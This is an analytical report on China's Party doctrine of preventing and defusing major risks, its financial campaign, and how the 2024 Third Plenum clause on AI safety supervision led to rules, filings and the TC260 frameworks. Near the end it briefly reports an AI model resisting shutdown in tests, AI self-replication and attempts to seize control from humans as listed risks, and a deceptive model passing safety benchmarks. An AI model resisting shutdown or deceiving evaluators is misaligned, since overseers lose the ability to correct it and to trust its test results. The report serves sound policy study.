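# China's doctrine of "preventing and defusing major risks" and its application to AI safety

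## What is the doctrine of preventing and defusing major risks?

"Preventing and defusing major risks" (防范化解重大风险) is a Chinese Communist Party doctrine that requires officials to stop serious dangers early and contain those that have already formed. Xi Jinping, who has led the Party since 2012, made this a duty of Party committees, governments and leading officials at every level. He has applied it to debt, online opinion, the loyalty of Party members and, since 2019, artificial intelligence. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a supervision system for AI safety in the part of its reform programme on national security, which is the doctrine's main field.

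### How a Party formula works

Chinese politics relies on fixed phrases. The top leader introduces one in a speech, or the Central Committee (the 200 or so full members who formally lead the Party between congresses) adopts it in a decision, and officials then repeat the wording exactly. State media publish a summary, and senior officials write essays in Party journals explaining what the phrase requires. Center for American Progress' *Chinese President Xi Jinping's Philosophy on Risk Management*, which includes a translation of one such essay, describes the journals *Study Times* and *Qiushi* as the channels that carry the leadership's orders to the rank and file.

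Study sessions come next. In April 2025, for instance, Lanzhou University's propaganda department compiled *学习参考* ("Study Reference") (2025), a 114-page reader of Xi's statements on national security for the university's Party study groups. Finally, provinces, counties and towns write their own plans, and superiors appraise their subordinates on the results.

A Party formula has no articles or definitions, and it binds officials through appraisal, promotion and Party discipline. The national legislature passes laws, which define terms, give powers to named agencies, set penalties and bind companies and citizens. No regulator can fine a company for breaching a Party formula, so a ministry or a legislature first has to write a rule to bind companies. The formula can still take effect faster than a statute, since officials who want to keep their posts will not wait for a law before following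 it.

### From the 2014 security concept to the "tough battles"

The doctrine is based on the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), which Xi set out on 15 April 2014 at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a new Party body that he chairs. He listed eleven kinds of security: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety.

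He also ranked some of them, calling the people's security the "purpose", political security the "root" and economic security the "foundation". Political security means the security of the Party's rule, the socialist system and the official ideology. In May 2019 Xi told a national police conference that defending political security meant defending the Party's long-term hold on power, which he called a bottom line that nothing may shake.

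The concept widened the list of things officials had to protect but did not specify how to protect them. In October 2015, in a passage that Lanzhou University also reprints, Xi warned that accumulated risks might surface all at once over the next five years. He set two aims, which correspond to "preventing" and "defusing": to let no major risk occur and, if one did occur, to withstand it and get through. At the Party's 19th Congress in October 2017, he named three "tough battles" for the country to win by 2020, against major risks, poverty and pollution. Leaders soon made finance the main focus of the battle against major risks.

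### The speech of 21 January 2019

The fullest statement of the doctrine came in a speech Xi gave at the Central Party School in Beijing. Chris Buckley (2019), in *2019 Is a Sensitive Year for China. Xi Is Nervous*, reported that Xi summoned hundreds of officials so abruptly that some had to reschedule local assemblies. The Party never published a transcript, only a summary by Xinhua, the state news agency, which reflects Xinhua's emphases as well as Xi's. CSIS, a Washington research institute, has published the summary in Chinese and English as *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*.

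Xi covered seven areas of risk: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and Party building. On ideology, he called for stronger guidance of public opinion and better political education of young people. On the economy, he called for a steady housing market and the closure of "zombie" firms that survive on credit. His social concerns were jobs, food safety, organised crime and the victims of mass investment fraud. The Party-building risks were corruption and slackness among the officials he was addressing.

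Most of what he said about technology concerned weaknesses such as duplicated spending, scattered research teams and national laboratories that had yet to be built, so the risk was largely that of falling behind. But he also called for an early-warning and monitoring system for the security of science and technology as a whole, and for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots. (In the Chinese text, this list of fields applies only to the legislation.) AI was therefore on the doctrine's agenda five and a half years before the 2024 decision, though Xinhua's summary does not describe what harm AI might do.

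Xi asked officials to watch for "black swans" and "grey rhinos", two terms that investors use. The Diplomat's *Stability and 'Struggle'* defines a black swan as an unlikely and unexpected event with dire consequences, and a grey rhino as a threat that everyone sees coming and nobody deals with. The terms fit the formula's two verbs, "prevent" and "defuse", fairly well. Officials can prevent a grey rhino, for example by refusing a licence to a shaky lender. They can only defuse (*huajie*, literally "to dissolve") a true black swan, for example by taking over a failed bank before its depositors panic.

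He then ordered four mechanisms, which Xinhua only names. Chen Yixin, at the time secretary-general of the Party commission that oversees the police and the courts, spelled them out in June 2019, in the essay that Hart and Link translated:

- Risk research and judgment: officials regularly search their own area for risk factors and early signs, draw conclusions and prepare countermeasures.
- Risk assessment of decisions: nobody takes a major decision without assessing its risks first.
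- Coordination: departments share information about risks and act together.
- Responsibility: each level answers for its own territory and may not pass the blame to another.

Chen did not specify how to make the assessment or what result would stop a decision. Hart and Link found the instructions at times so vague that lower officials could hardly have known what to do. Writing in early 2020, as COVID-19 spread from Wuhan, they pointed out that the vagueness was useful to Xi, who could now claim to have foreseen the crisis and blame local officials for not acting on his orders. A year earlier, Wu Qiang, a political analyst in Beijing, had similarly told Buckley that the speech spread liability for risks downward from Xi.

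Wuhan also exposed a conflict within the doctrine, because officials had to report every danger early but could not speak without permission. Chen had told officials to "see things early, move quickly". But police in the city reprimanded the doctors who first raised the alarm, and the mayor later said that local officials needed authorisation before releasing such information.

The doctrine's breadth also drew criticism. "If everything is a risk, you can end up mitigating nothing," the China analyst Jude Blanchette told Buckley. Chen in effect answers this in his essay. He argues that financial losses become protests and a rumour online becomes trouble on the street, so an official who watches only one field will miss the point at which a danger crosses into another. This is a reasonable argument for sharing information between departments, but it is much less help to an official with a limited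 budget who has to decide which of seven fields comes first.

### Bottom-line thinking

The January session paired the formula with bottom-line thinking (底线思维). *Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios* (Xi'an International Studies University, 2021) quotes Xi's definition of the term, which is to prepare for the bad outcome in everything while striving for the best one, so as to be ready, stay calm when something happens and keep the initiative.

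English versions of the term can mislead because "worst-case scenario thinking" has been used to translate two different Chinese terms. Beijing Review (2020) uses it in the session's title. In May 2023, Xi told the National Security Commission to hold to "bottom-line thinking and worst-case scenario thinking", as The Week's *Xi Jinping tells national security team to prepare for 'worst-case scenario'* quotes him. There, "worst-case scenario thinking" translates a harsher term, 极限思维, roughly "thinking at the limit".

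A bottom line here means an outcome that must not happen. The Party theorist Xin Ming once listed five in *Study Times*, according to a summary by CCAS, an Indian research centre. The five, none of which includes a number, are that nobody may challenge Party rule, there must be no systemic financial risk, the country must control key technologies, nobody may breach environmental red lines, and nobody may sacrifice core national interests.

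Bottom-line thinking sets no probability, threshold or limit on cost. An engineer designing a river dyke sets the first two explicitly and the third by implication, because she builds it to hold a once-in-a-hundred-years flood and accepts that a larger one will go over the top. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a curb on lending would cut the yearly chance of a banking crisis from 2% to 1%, and that a crisis would cost 20% of a year's output. The curb would save an average of 0.2% of output a year, and a cost-benefit analyst would reject it if it cost more than that. But if a crisis simply must not happen, as bottom-line thinking holds, there is no ground for refusing the curb even if it costs 2% of output a year.

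Leaving the numbers out has some merit, because nobody knows the probability of a true black swan and a made-up figure can do more harm than none. In the same speech, Xi also told officials to balance steady growth against risk prevention and to get the "rhythm and intensity" right. But he didn't say how much growth to give up for a given reduction in risk, so someone has to decide that case by case.

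### The campaign against financial risk, 2017 to 2020

Officials' use of the formula is easiest to check in finance, because much of the result is reported in figures. The bottom line there was to have no systemic financial risk, the risk of a failure that spreads through the whole system. Debt was a clear example of a grey rhino. *Hold the Bottom Line of No Systemic Financial Risks*, an article the People's Bank of China wrote after the 2017 congress, put the economy's total debt at 247% of yearly output at the end of 2016. The ratio had climbed by an average of ten percentage points a year since 2008, according to China Banking News.

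On that trend, the ratio would have reached about 277% by the end of 2019, but it was roughly 254%. Regulators held it down by restricting "shadow banking", or lending by firms outside the regulated banks, which shrank by 20 trillion yuan (about $3 trillion) from its peak. Banks also disposed of 5.8 trillion yuan of bad loans in three years, more than in the previous eight years.

The central bank's account of the campaign in *China Financial Stability Report 2021* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2021) gives examples of both preventing and defusing risks. To defuse existing risks, the authorities took over Baoshang Bank and nine institutions controlled by one conglomerate, the Mingtian Group. To prevent new ones, they created an extra capital reserve for banks to build up in good times and began to regulate how much banks lend against property. The debt ratio rose again in 2020 with the pandemic, and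 Zhang and Liu credit the earlier restraint with making room for that borrowing.

Regulators were harshest on peer-to-peer lenders, websites that matched savers directly with borrowers. The banking regulator counted more than 3,600 in operation in November 2015 and 427 in October 2019, according to Caixin's *Is China's Once-Booming P2P Sector Facing a Dead End* (2019). By August 2020 there were 29. Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020) reported that none were left by mid-November. Xinhua puts the peak at about 5,000 platforms and Reuters at around 6,000, probably because they count different things. The clean-up began in 2016, before the "tough battle", which at most gave it a higher priority and a deadline.

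Savers paid for much of this. The sector had 50 million investors at its peak, and failed platforms still owed them more than 800 billion yuan in August 2020, according to Caixin's *China's 3-Year Crackdown Leaves Just 3 P2P Lenders Standing* (2020). Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021) reported that police had recovered a little over 80 billion by February 2021. Some victims had invested their pensions, and some protested in the streets. South China Morning Post's *China's P2P purge leaves millions of victims out in the cold* described a real fear of social unrest. Chen had warned that financial risks could turn into social ones in this way.

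The closures did not cause all of these losses. Huang, in *Why Did the Peer-to-Peer Lending Market Fail in China*, traces them to frequent fraud and collapse among the platforms, and many platforms would have failed even without the closures. The stronger complaint is that regulators acted too late. From 2013 to 2018, China's peer-to-peer trading volume exceeded that of the rest of the world combined. Early detection would have meant strict licensing near the start of that period, when there was far less money to lose.

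The campaign to reduce debt also hurt private companies. Their debts rose from 51.6% to 55.8% of their assets in the first half of 2018, while the ratio at state-owned firms fell slightly. Caixin's *What Deleveraging?* (2018), the source of these figures, attributes the rise to the campaign, which made credit more expensive, and to a separate drive against overcapacity, which had raised the price of raw materials.

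Logan Wright argues in *Grasping Shadows* that the deleveraging campaign halved credit growth and that China's long economic slowdown began with it. He calls the campaign the "only logical starting point" for explaining the slowdown. That seems too strong, since those years also brought a trade war with the United States, but it is hard to dispute that the campaign slowed growth. CSIS's *Timeline of China's Deleveraging Campaign* similarly concludes that the campaign made the financial system safer in the short term but slowed the economy substantially and created new kinds of credit risk.

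The authorities avoided a systemic crisis in those years. The bottom line defined the outcome to avoid, but they had to work out the instruments, the pace and the acceptable damage as they went. They settled on slowing the rise in the debt ratio for the banks and on eliminating peer-to-peer lending altogether.

### The formula in a small town

On 28 May 2019, four months after Xi's speech, the Party committee of Niangziguan, a town of 11,446 people in Shanxi province, issued a plan for its own "tough battle" against major risks. CSIS translated the plan as *Notice on the Issuance of the "Niangziguan Town Program"* (2019). The committee cited Xi's speech and a county plan as its authority and assigned the villages 43 tasks in seven fields. Unlike Xi, it did not treat the external environment as a separate field, and it added pollution and workplace safety.

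Some of the tasks address local problems, such as unpaid wages, water quality and lorries carrying dangerous chemicals on steep mountain roads. Others require the villages to guard against "color revolutions", spies and overseas Catholic forces. The introduction to the translation, CSIS's *How the CCP Governs*, says that local officials may believe in such threats, but that Xi's campaign had more likely simply spread down to small-town government.

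The mechanisms also reached the villages, which had to search for risks every half month (the English translation mistakenly says "every six months") and assess risks before each decision, with the results counting towards their officials' appraisal. The financial campaign took the form of an order to clean up peer-to-peer lending and, in the case of one failed local platform, to keep key people under "stabilization and control".

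One field in the town's plan is titled "economic and technological". Its five tasks cover illegal fundraising, financial risk, government debt, company debt and laid-off workers. The plan includes none of the early warning or legislation on AI that Xi had asked for in January.

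## What did the 2024 Third Plenum decide about AI safety?

The Central Committee called on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause is twelve characters long in Chinese and closes a paragraph on public emergencies and everyday hazards. The Committee did not name a responsible agency or list the risks to be overseen, so analysts disagree about how significant the clause is.

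### What a Third Plenum can order

A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee. The third in each five-year term traditionally deals with economic reform, and the 1978 one began "Reform and Opening Up", according to Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. A communiqué usually comes out when the meeting ends, and the full text of the decision follows a few days later (China Studies Centre, *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee*, 2024). The 2024 plenum met in Beijing from 15 to 18 July, with 199 full members and 165 alternates attending, according to its communiqué (reprinted by Beijing Institute of Technology, 2024).

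Much like a Party formula, the decision (a "resolution" in the official English) binds officials but not companies. The Central Committee made Party committees at every level responsible for carrying it out, told inspectors to check progress on the major reforms, and set 2029 as the deadline for all of its roughly 300 measures. Bit Wise calls it an aspirational document that sets high-level priorities rather than specific targets.

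Xi chaired the group that drafted the resolution. He told the plenum in his *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee* that the group received 1,911 suggestions and made 221 revisions, and that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, met three times to review drafts. The AI clause therefore had the top leaders' approval, whoever proposed it. *Steady as Xi goes* (Clarke and Guan, 2024) cites the analyst Neil Thomas's finding that drafters accepted about 12% of suggestions in 2024, compared with 21% at the 2013 plenum. Thomas takes this as a sign that Xi increasingly discourages internal debate.

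### Twelve characters

The clause reads 建立人工智能安全监管制度. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Matt Sheehan gives "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" as a more direct translation than the official one. The word translated as "safety", 安全 (*anquan*), can also mean "security". Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute.

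The term "supervision system" (监管制度) leaves open what form the AI safety system would take. Elsewhere in the decision, the Central Committee used the same term for the routine regulation of online platforms and for a scheme requiring polluting factories to hold emissions permits. An AI safety supervision system could therefore mean anything from periodic inspections to a licence for each model.

*Anquan* is harder to translate because it can mean either "safety" or "security." In English-language debates, "AI safety" often refers to extreme dangers from the technology itself, such as a system that escapes human control. "Security" suggests other concerns, such as protecting models from cyberattack and keeping politically sensitive content out of their answers, both of which Sheehan says *anquan* can cover. A regulator focused on safety would test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen,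 while one focused on security could be satisfied once the model kept its data safe and avoided forbidden topics.

The Party's own translators chose "safety". Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, notes this choice in *AI Safety in China* (2025) because official translations of some earlier documents used "security". The choice is weak evidence, though, since officials work from the Chinese text and the Chinese word has not changed. Other translations vary. Zhang Qizi and Li Wei, economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote about the clause under the English title *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (2025). CSIS's translation of an official study guide, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, uses "AI safety" in the heading of the question on the clause and "AI security" in the first line of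 the answer.

### The company the clause keeps

The AI clause comes at the end of item 51, in part XIII of the decision, which covers national security and opens with an instruction to apply the holistic national security concept. The part's four items cover the national security system as a whole (item 50), public security governance (item 51), social governance, including policing and the handling of petitions (item 52), and security matters that involve foreign countries (item 53). The table follows item 51 in order, using the official English text from the CPC Central Committee.

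| Field in item 51 | Verb in Chinese and in the official English | *Anquan* in the official English |
|---|---|---|
| Public emergencies and disaster relief | 健全, 完善, 强化, 提高 (improve, refine, bolster, strengthen) | safety |
| Workplace accidents | 完善 (improve) | safety |
| Food and drugs | 完善 (refine) | safety |
| Biological hazards | 健全 (refine) | biosafety and biosecurity |
| Computer networks | 加强 (strengthen) | cybersecurity |
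| Artificial intelligence | 建立 (institute) | safety |

The Central Committee used the word "establish" only for AI. In every other field it wanted officials to improve something they already had, so it evidently thought that AI safety still lacked its own supervision system. Readers can't infer much from the English word in the right-hand column, because the translators used "safety", "security" and both together for the same Chinese word within one paragraph.

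Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, has a separate clause in item 40, in the part on culture. There the Central Committee promised to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" (完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制). The sentence before it is about managing news and online public opinion together, and the one after it is about the rule of law online and the protection of minors. Here the verb is "improve", which fits, as China had issued rules for generative AI a year earlier. (The decision's other two mentions of AI are in a list of strategic industries and a list of fields for Belt and Road cooperation.)

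Because of this separation, Sheehan concludes "with confidence" that the safety clause does not refer to the Party's worries about AI-generated content. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) instead combines the two clauses and presents the supervision system as part of the effort to manage generative AI. Ten other items stand between the clauses in the decision, which favours Sheehan's reading.

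But the regulators who apply the clauses may not separate them so sharply. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, told Xinhua what the plenum meant for his field. On AI, he promised to hold safety/security "bottom lines" through standards for testing and emergency response. He wanted to prevent misuse in the form of leaked personal data, fake information and intellectual property violations, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. At least one of these, fake information, is a content problem.

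### Does the text apply the formula to AI?

The decision does not apply the language of "preventing and defusing major risks" to AI. Its Chinese text uses the verbs "prevent and defuse" (防范化解) once, in item 17, about the hidden debt of local governments. The full phrase, with "major risks", does not appear, and neither does "bottom-line thinking". The communiqué uses the verbs twice, first about risks in property, local government debt and small and medium-sized financial institutions, and then about ideological risk. These were already the doctrine's main targets in 2019. The communiqué does not mention AI.

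Xi came a little closer to linking AI with major risks in his explanation to the plenum. He gave "major risks and challenges" as one of four reasons for the reforms, repeated his warning about black swans and grey rhinos, and called for sound institutions "to prevent and defuse risks". Later, under the heading of balancing development and security, he highlighted some national security measures. He chose only two from item 51 of the decision, the response to public emergencies and the oversight of AI, and left out food, drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. He seems to have thought the AI clause was one of the more important in that part of the decision, but he did not describe AI as a black swan, a grey rhino or a major risk.

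The tie between AI and the formula is therefore an inference from the clause's position, and the 2024 decision itself does not class AI among the "major risks". The inference is reasonable because the national security part rests on the holistic concept, the formula is guidance for officials on how to protect what that concept covers, and item 50 calls for risk monitoring and early warning across national security. Six months after the plenum, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang used the doctrine's vocabulary for AI when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that disorderly competition over AI was a "gray rhino", as Concordia AI reports.

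### What the official commentary added

The study guide that CSIS translated comes from two Party publishing houses, one under the Propaganda Department and one under the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Question 97 is entirely about the AI clause. The compilers give three reasons for a supervision system: AI is developing fast, high-quality growth depends on it, and China wants to help lead global AI governance. They want China to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to give up growth "at the expense of safety".

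The dangers they name are changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. They add that a disruptive technology may carry risks that are hard to foresee. They do not mention loss of human control, weapons or cyberattacks.

The compilers call AI safety an important part of the holistic national security concept. They also cite Xi's call for the "assessment and prevention" (研判和防范) of AI's potential risks. The word translated here as "assessment", *yanpan* (研判), is the same one translated as "research and judgment" in the first of the four mechanisms he ordered in 2019. This is the closest their answer comes to the doctrine, since it too omits the formula. Two questions earlier, they list sixteen fields of national security, from politics to the polar regions. AI is not on the list, though they present it as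 incomplete.

Sheehan reports that an article in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, stressed the potential safety risks of large models. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose models safe and controllable. This is much closer to what Western researchers mean by AI safety.

The study guide is probably the better evidence of what officials were supposed to learn, because Party study groups worked from such material. In a talk on *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng pointed out that Xi and other members of the Standing Committee had co-edited official study materials on the decision. Question 97 emphasizes jobs and privacy. The newspaper article is evidence only that frontier risks had become an acceptable subject in the Party's main paper.

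The clause was broad enough for scholars to extend its meaning in other ways too. Zhang and Li describe the supervision system as both a necessary response to AI's risks and a first step towards removing institutional constraints and creating new economic growth.

### Public danger or stock phrase?

In a social media thread quoted by Bit Wise, Sheehan first called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" of AI safety concerns reaching the top leadership, adding, "Big deal, imho." By late August he called it "brief, but potentially consequential".

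Sheehan bases his argument mainly on where the clause appears. It comes after disaster relief, food and drugs, and biosafety, while content has a clause elsewhere, so the leaders probably meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He also cites events from the preceding year. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, had co-signed a warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. In October 2023 Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain under human control, and weeks later China signed the declaration of the UK's AI Safety Summit. (Sheehan concedes that China also signed to keep its seat in international talks.) Concordia AI reads the clause's position the same way and expected the leadership to follow through, though it could not tell how.

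AI's position in the decision shows that the leaders regarded it as a danger to the public, but gives little indication of how large a danger they had in mind. The same passage covers workplace accidents and unsafe food, which mostly do their harm in many small incidents and which the state deals with through routine inspection. In the Chinese text, AI shares its sentence only with cybersecurity, a field the CAC already regulated.

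A sceptic could argue that "safe and controllable AI" is a stock phrase that leaders can repeat without committing anyone to anything. Sheehan himself notes that leaders had for years promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and that the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control. Clarke and Guan do not discuss the AI clause, but they found little new substance in the decision and read its security language as making more policy areas serve the Party's political security.

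Rebecca Arcesati, of the Berlin research institute MERICS, also writes that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Her comments appear in DigiChina's *Forum*, in a set of expert responses to a speech Xi gave in July 2026. She says Xi's first known mention of a "loss of control" specific to AI came in that speech, two years after the plenum. Even after the speech, she was unsure whether China's leaders worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, recalled that safety used to get "a dutiful nod" in leaders' remarks.

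These comments make it less likely that the 2024 drafters were thinking mainly of runaway AI, but the clause still required officials to build a system of some kind. The Central Committee told them to establish something new, set a 2029 deadline for all the reforms in the decision, and made Party inspectors responsible for checking on the major ones. Xi also singled the clause out in his speech. The sceptics have a stronger case about what the system had to cover, because one that checked only for data leaks and fake news would satisfy the wording just as well as one that tested whether models could help with biological weapons.

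Sheehan suggested watching for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, or for regulations requiring developers to test their models for particular dangers. Concordia AI also suggested watching for progress on a national AI law. More documents alone would not settle the matter. The standards committee TC260 included loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and Xi called for AI laws and risk monitoring at a Politburo session in April 2025, but neither imposed any obligations on companies.

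The evidence from 2026 is still mixed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the authorities were still concerned mainly with information security and content. In September, however, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. A regulator can easily issue such a warning. The sceptics would find it much harder to explain a decision to hold back a commercially valuable model because it had failed a test for one of those dangers.

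## What rules and institutions have followed from the decision?

China's strongest control over AI is the CAC's filing regime for public chatbots and image generators, which began a year before the Third Plenum decision. Since the decision in July 2024, regulators have extended that regime and published three versions of a voluntary safety framework. The legislature has also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. China had no national AI law as of November 2026.

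### The filing regime

The CAC began with provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022 and come first in Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey of the binding rules. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning machine-made text, voices, images and virtual people, followed in January 2023. The CAC's interim measures on generative AI came in July 2023 and are the basis of the filing regime.

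Concordia AI says the process called "filing" (备案) resembles licensing. It cites a Chinese consulting company and other analysts for the following steps. The developer first tests its model against a bank of questions about the risks in a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. It then gives regulators access to the model before release so they can check the results themselves. The provincial and national cyberspace offices must both approve.

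The test questions mostly concern discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values". TC260 also mentioned some "long-term risks" in the document, including deception and self-replication by AI systems, but Concordia AI describes the tests as covering content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

A service needs to file if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning it could sway or organise the public. Filing therefore depends on the service's reach rather than its model's capabilities, so a company could train a very capable model and use it only in its own laboratory without filing.

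By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing process. A year later the total was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest count, in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), is 1,245 services by 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps had registered with a local office, a lighter procedure open to products that only call a model already on file. Every app must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number.

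The plenum contributed little to this growth. The rules, the test and the two-level approval were in place before July 2024, and more companies have since launched products subject to them.

### TC260's Framework

The first new document was TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), published on 9 September, less than eight weeks after the plenum. The decision had not used the doctrine's verbs, "prevent" and "defuse", for AI, but the framework does. Its English text makes "effectively preventing and defusing AI safety risks" the "starting point and ultimate goal" of governance, though it leaves out the word "major".

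TC260 presented the Framework as a way of carrying out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and did not mention the plenum in its introduction. China Media Project nonetheless treats the Framework as a first sketch of the supervision system. This reading has some support, since the head of the CAC had linked new safety standards to the plenum in August 2024. But a catalogue this detailed probably took longer to write than the eight weeks between the plenum and its release, so the plenum may have affected its timing more than its content.

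The committee's Framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology (models, data and systems) and those that arise in use (online, in the physical world, in what people believe, and in ethics). It matches technical and managerial measures to each group, but it is not binding. China Media Project calls it a roadmap, "or even a wishlist", for how the authorities want the industry to think.

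TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", and requiring protection throughout their life, from design to maintenance. This would have changed the filing regime considerably, since such a rule could apply to a powerful model before it had any public users. The CAC's notice of November 2026 still uses the public-opinion test.

TC260 issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025 and, under the CAC's guidance, version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. Version 3.0 puts more weight on grading risks and matching measures to the grade. It also calls for companies to have emergency procedures and assigns tasks to each party, according to CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, described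 three layers of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks.

It is unclear how much of this exists. Two years after the first Framework, a CAC official was still asking for some fairly basic tests. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data and technology centre said that China still needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

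### The emergency plan and the April 2025 Politburo session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about chips, research and industrial use. In one paragraph on risk, Xi called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", and for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, but the speech placed no duty on companies.

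Specialists disagreed about how much was new. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote in an earlier DigiChina forum that the summary was strikingly consistent with past Party messages on AI, despite changes in the technology. The summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence. Zheng Nanning, the expert who lectured to the Politburo, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner added that the summary gave only a brief glimpse of the Party's thinking, and that regulators were clearly aware of recent developments.

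Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a stronger message about risk in Xi's reference to "unprecedented risks and challenges", which he called Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. He took the specific measures as a sign of "imminent regulatory action".

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a position between the two. They agreed that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, and they found a whole paragraph on safety unusual in such a summary. But Xi had named no particular technology or danger, and the standards bodies already had detailed work plans, so they were unsure whether his words would speed anything up. In their view, the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

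They also pointed out that the idea of monitoring and emergency response predated the speech. AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan both refer to similar mechanisms. The plan sets out how government departments should prepare for disasters and does not regulate AI developers, but it suggests that AI emergencies were already part of the state's ordinary disaster planning two months before Xi raised them at the Politburo.

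Singer was right that more regulation was coming, but its content fits Toner's reading better, because the binding rules of the following year and a half mostly extended the CAC's existing concerns to new products.

### New law and new rules

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Article 20, the state supports AI research, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). The Central Committee used the same Chinese term for "security supervision", 安全监管, in its clause on AI. This is the closest the plenum's wording has come to being written into a statute.

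The article is binding law, but the passage describes what "the state" does. It does not require developers to run tests or report accidents, and it sets no penalty. Its practical use is to give ministries a basis for their own rules. Zou Xuegeng, the legal scholar whose article Cowhig translated, sees it as confirming in statute a balance between development and security that earlier regulations had struck.

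The CAC's measures on "human-like interactive services" have affected companies more directly. The CAC published a draft around the start of 2026, which contained the first systematic rules for AI companions. Han Kun's lawyers listed the measures as issued by April, and one such service completed its filing that September or October. In September the Supreme People's Court published opinions on how judges should decide AI disputes, including cases about face-swapping and voice-cloning.

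Regulators also run campaigns. In 2025 the CAC ran one against the misuse of AI and another against problems with platform algorithms. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) names such campaigns, filing and safety assessment as the core of China's approach. The report also found gaps in enforcement, with many AI-made clips on short-video sites still unlabelled, partly because detection was inaccurate and expensive.

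By April 2026 Han Kun's lawyers thought that China's system of AI regulation had basically taken shape. They were advising companies on the rules they had to obey, and those rules do form a working system for content, data and consumer protection. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), published that October in Xinhua's magazine Outlook, instead looks ahead to the kind of system that the plenum had asked for. It describes local AI laws as scouting the way for national rules on "AI safety supervision", which it presents as the next step.

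### Loss of control, from document to document

The difference is clearest for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. In the first Framework, TC260 warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". It listed this warning last among the risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing views of work and childbearing.

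The measures recommended for that group of risks barely address them. TC260 advised developers to screen training data and outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety with emergency controls. Those controls might help if such a system misbehaved, but none of the measures for that group deals with detecting a model that resists correction. Concordia AI likewise found that the technical measures largely lacked provisions for frontier risks.

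Later documents give loss of control more prominence. In January 2025 TC260 put it on a draft list of subjects for future standards. The second Framework dealt with it in its governance principles, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). ChinaTechNews also reports that the government is now writing rules meant to leave decisions with the users of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. These rules would be the closest China has come to regulating loss of control, but they concern agents that overstep their instructions, which is a smaller problem than a model that evades its developer.

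Testing lags behind the warnings. In 2024 an industry alliance and CAICT launched a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that included some on AI "consciousness", such as hostility to humanity. A deceptive model could give the right answers to such questions. CAICT knows of better methods. Its 2026 report described an experiment by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and discussed decoy tasks that can expose abilities a model hides.

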